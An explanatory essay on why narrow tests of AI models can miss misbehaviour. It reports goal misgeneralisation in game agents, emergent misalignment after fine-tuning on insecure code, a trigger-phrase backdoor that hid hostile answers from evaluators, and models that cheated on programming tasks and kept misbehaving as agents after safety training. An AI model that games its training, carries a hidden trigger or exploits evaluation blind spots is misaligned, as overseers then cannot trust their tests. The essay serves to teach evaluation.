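In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained AI agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers did not intend.

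The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so nobody could have worked out from those levels which goal an agent had learned. When the researchers put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents collected more keys than they needed.

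In a third game, a mouse looked for cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and others later studied one of the trained networks. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze. They concluded that the network had several context-dependent goals. This fits shard theory, though the network was far simpler than a language model.

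An evaluator who knows how a system was trained can look for features that always occurred together in training, then test the system on cases that separate them. For the purchasing model, he would want to know whether the certified suppliers in its training examples also had the best safety records. A game has few such features, but nobody could list them all for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

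Training a model in one context can also change its behaviour in others that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In a version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

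Whether training on flawed code made the model hostile elsewhere depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When Betley and colleagues changed the user's requests so that the flawed code was for a security class, the same kind of code did not have this effect. In later experiments, members of the group trained a model to use outdated nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were in that century, naming the telegraph as a recent invention. An evaluator who had tested the model only on birds would probably not have predicted this.

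Even when training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour widely, a narrow test may not reveal the model's values, because the change may not be visible in every context it affects. If the model gives a hostile answer to one question in 100 in the context tested, an evaluator who asks ten questions will see no hostile answers about 90% of the time.

Repeated testing in some contexts may reveal nothing about how a model behaves in others. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent. The training affected more than the model's code, but an evaluator who did not know the phrase would have judged the model harmless.

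Ordinary safety training can create a similar gap. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on conversations made the models behave well in conversations, but they still misbehaved when working on tasks as agents. Gringras cites this result as evidence that safety may not carry over from one way of using a model to another.

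Suppose cheating raises a model's rate of misbehaviour from zero to 20% in conversations and 40% in agentic tasks, and safety training then lowers it to zero in conversations but only to 35% in agentic tasks. An evaluator who tested only conversations would have noticed the original problem but would now think the safety training had solved it. A bad result in a narrow test is therefore a good reason to look for problems elsewhere, but a good result is weak evidence that there are none. Even a bad result is hard to interpret without some knowledge of how the model was trained, since the model that learned to write insecure code for a class also wrote insecure code but was not hostile in other conversations.
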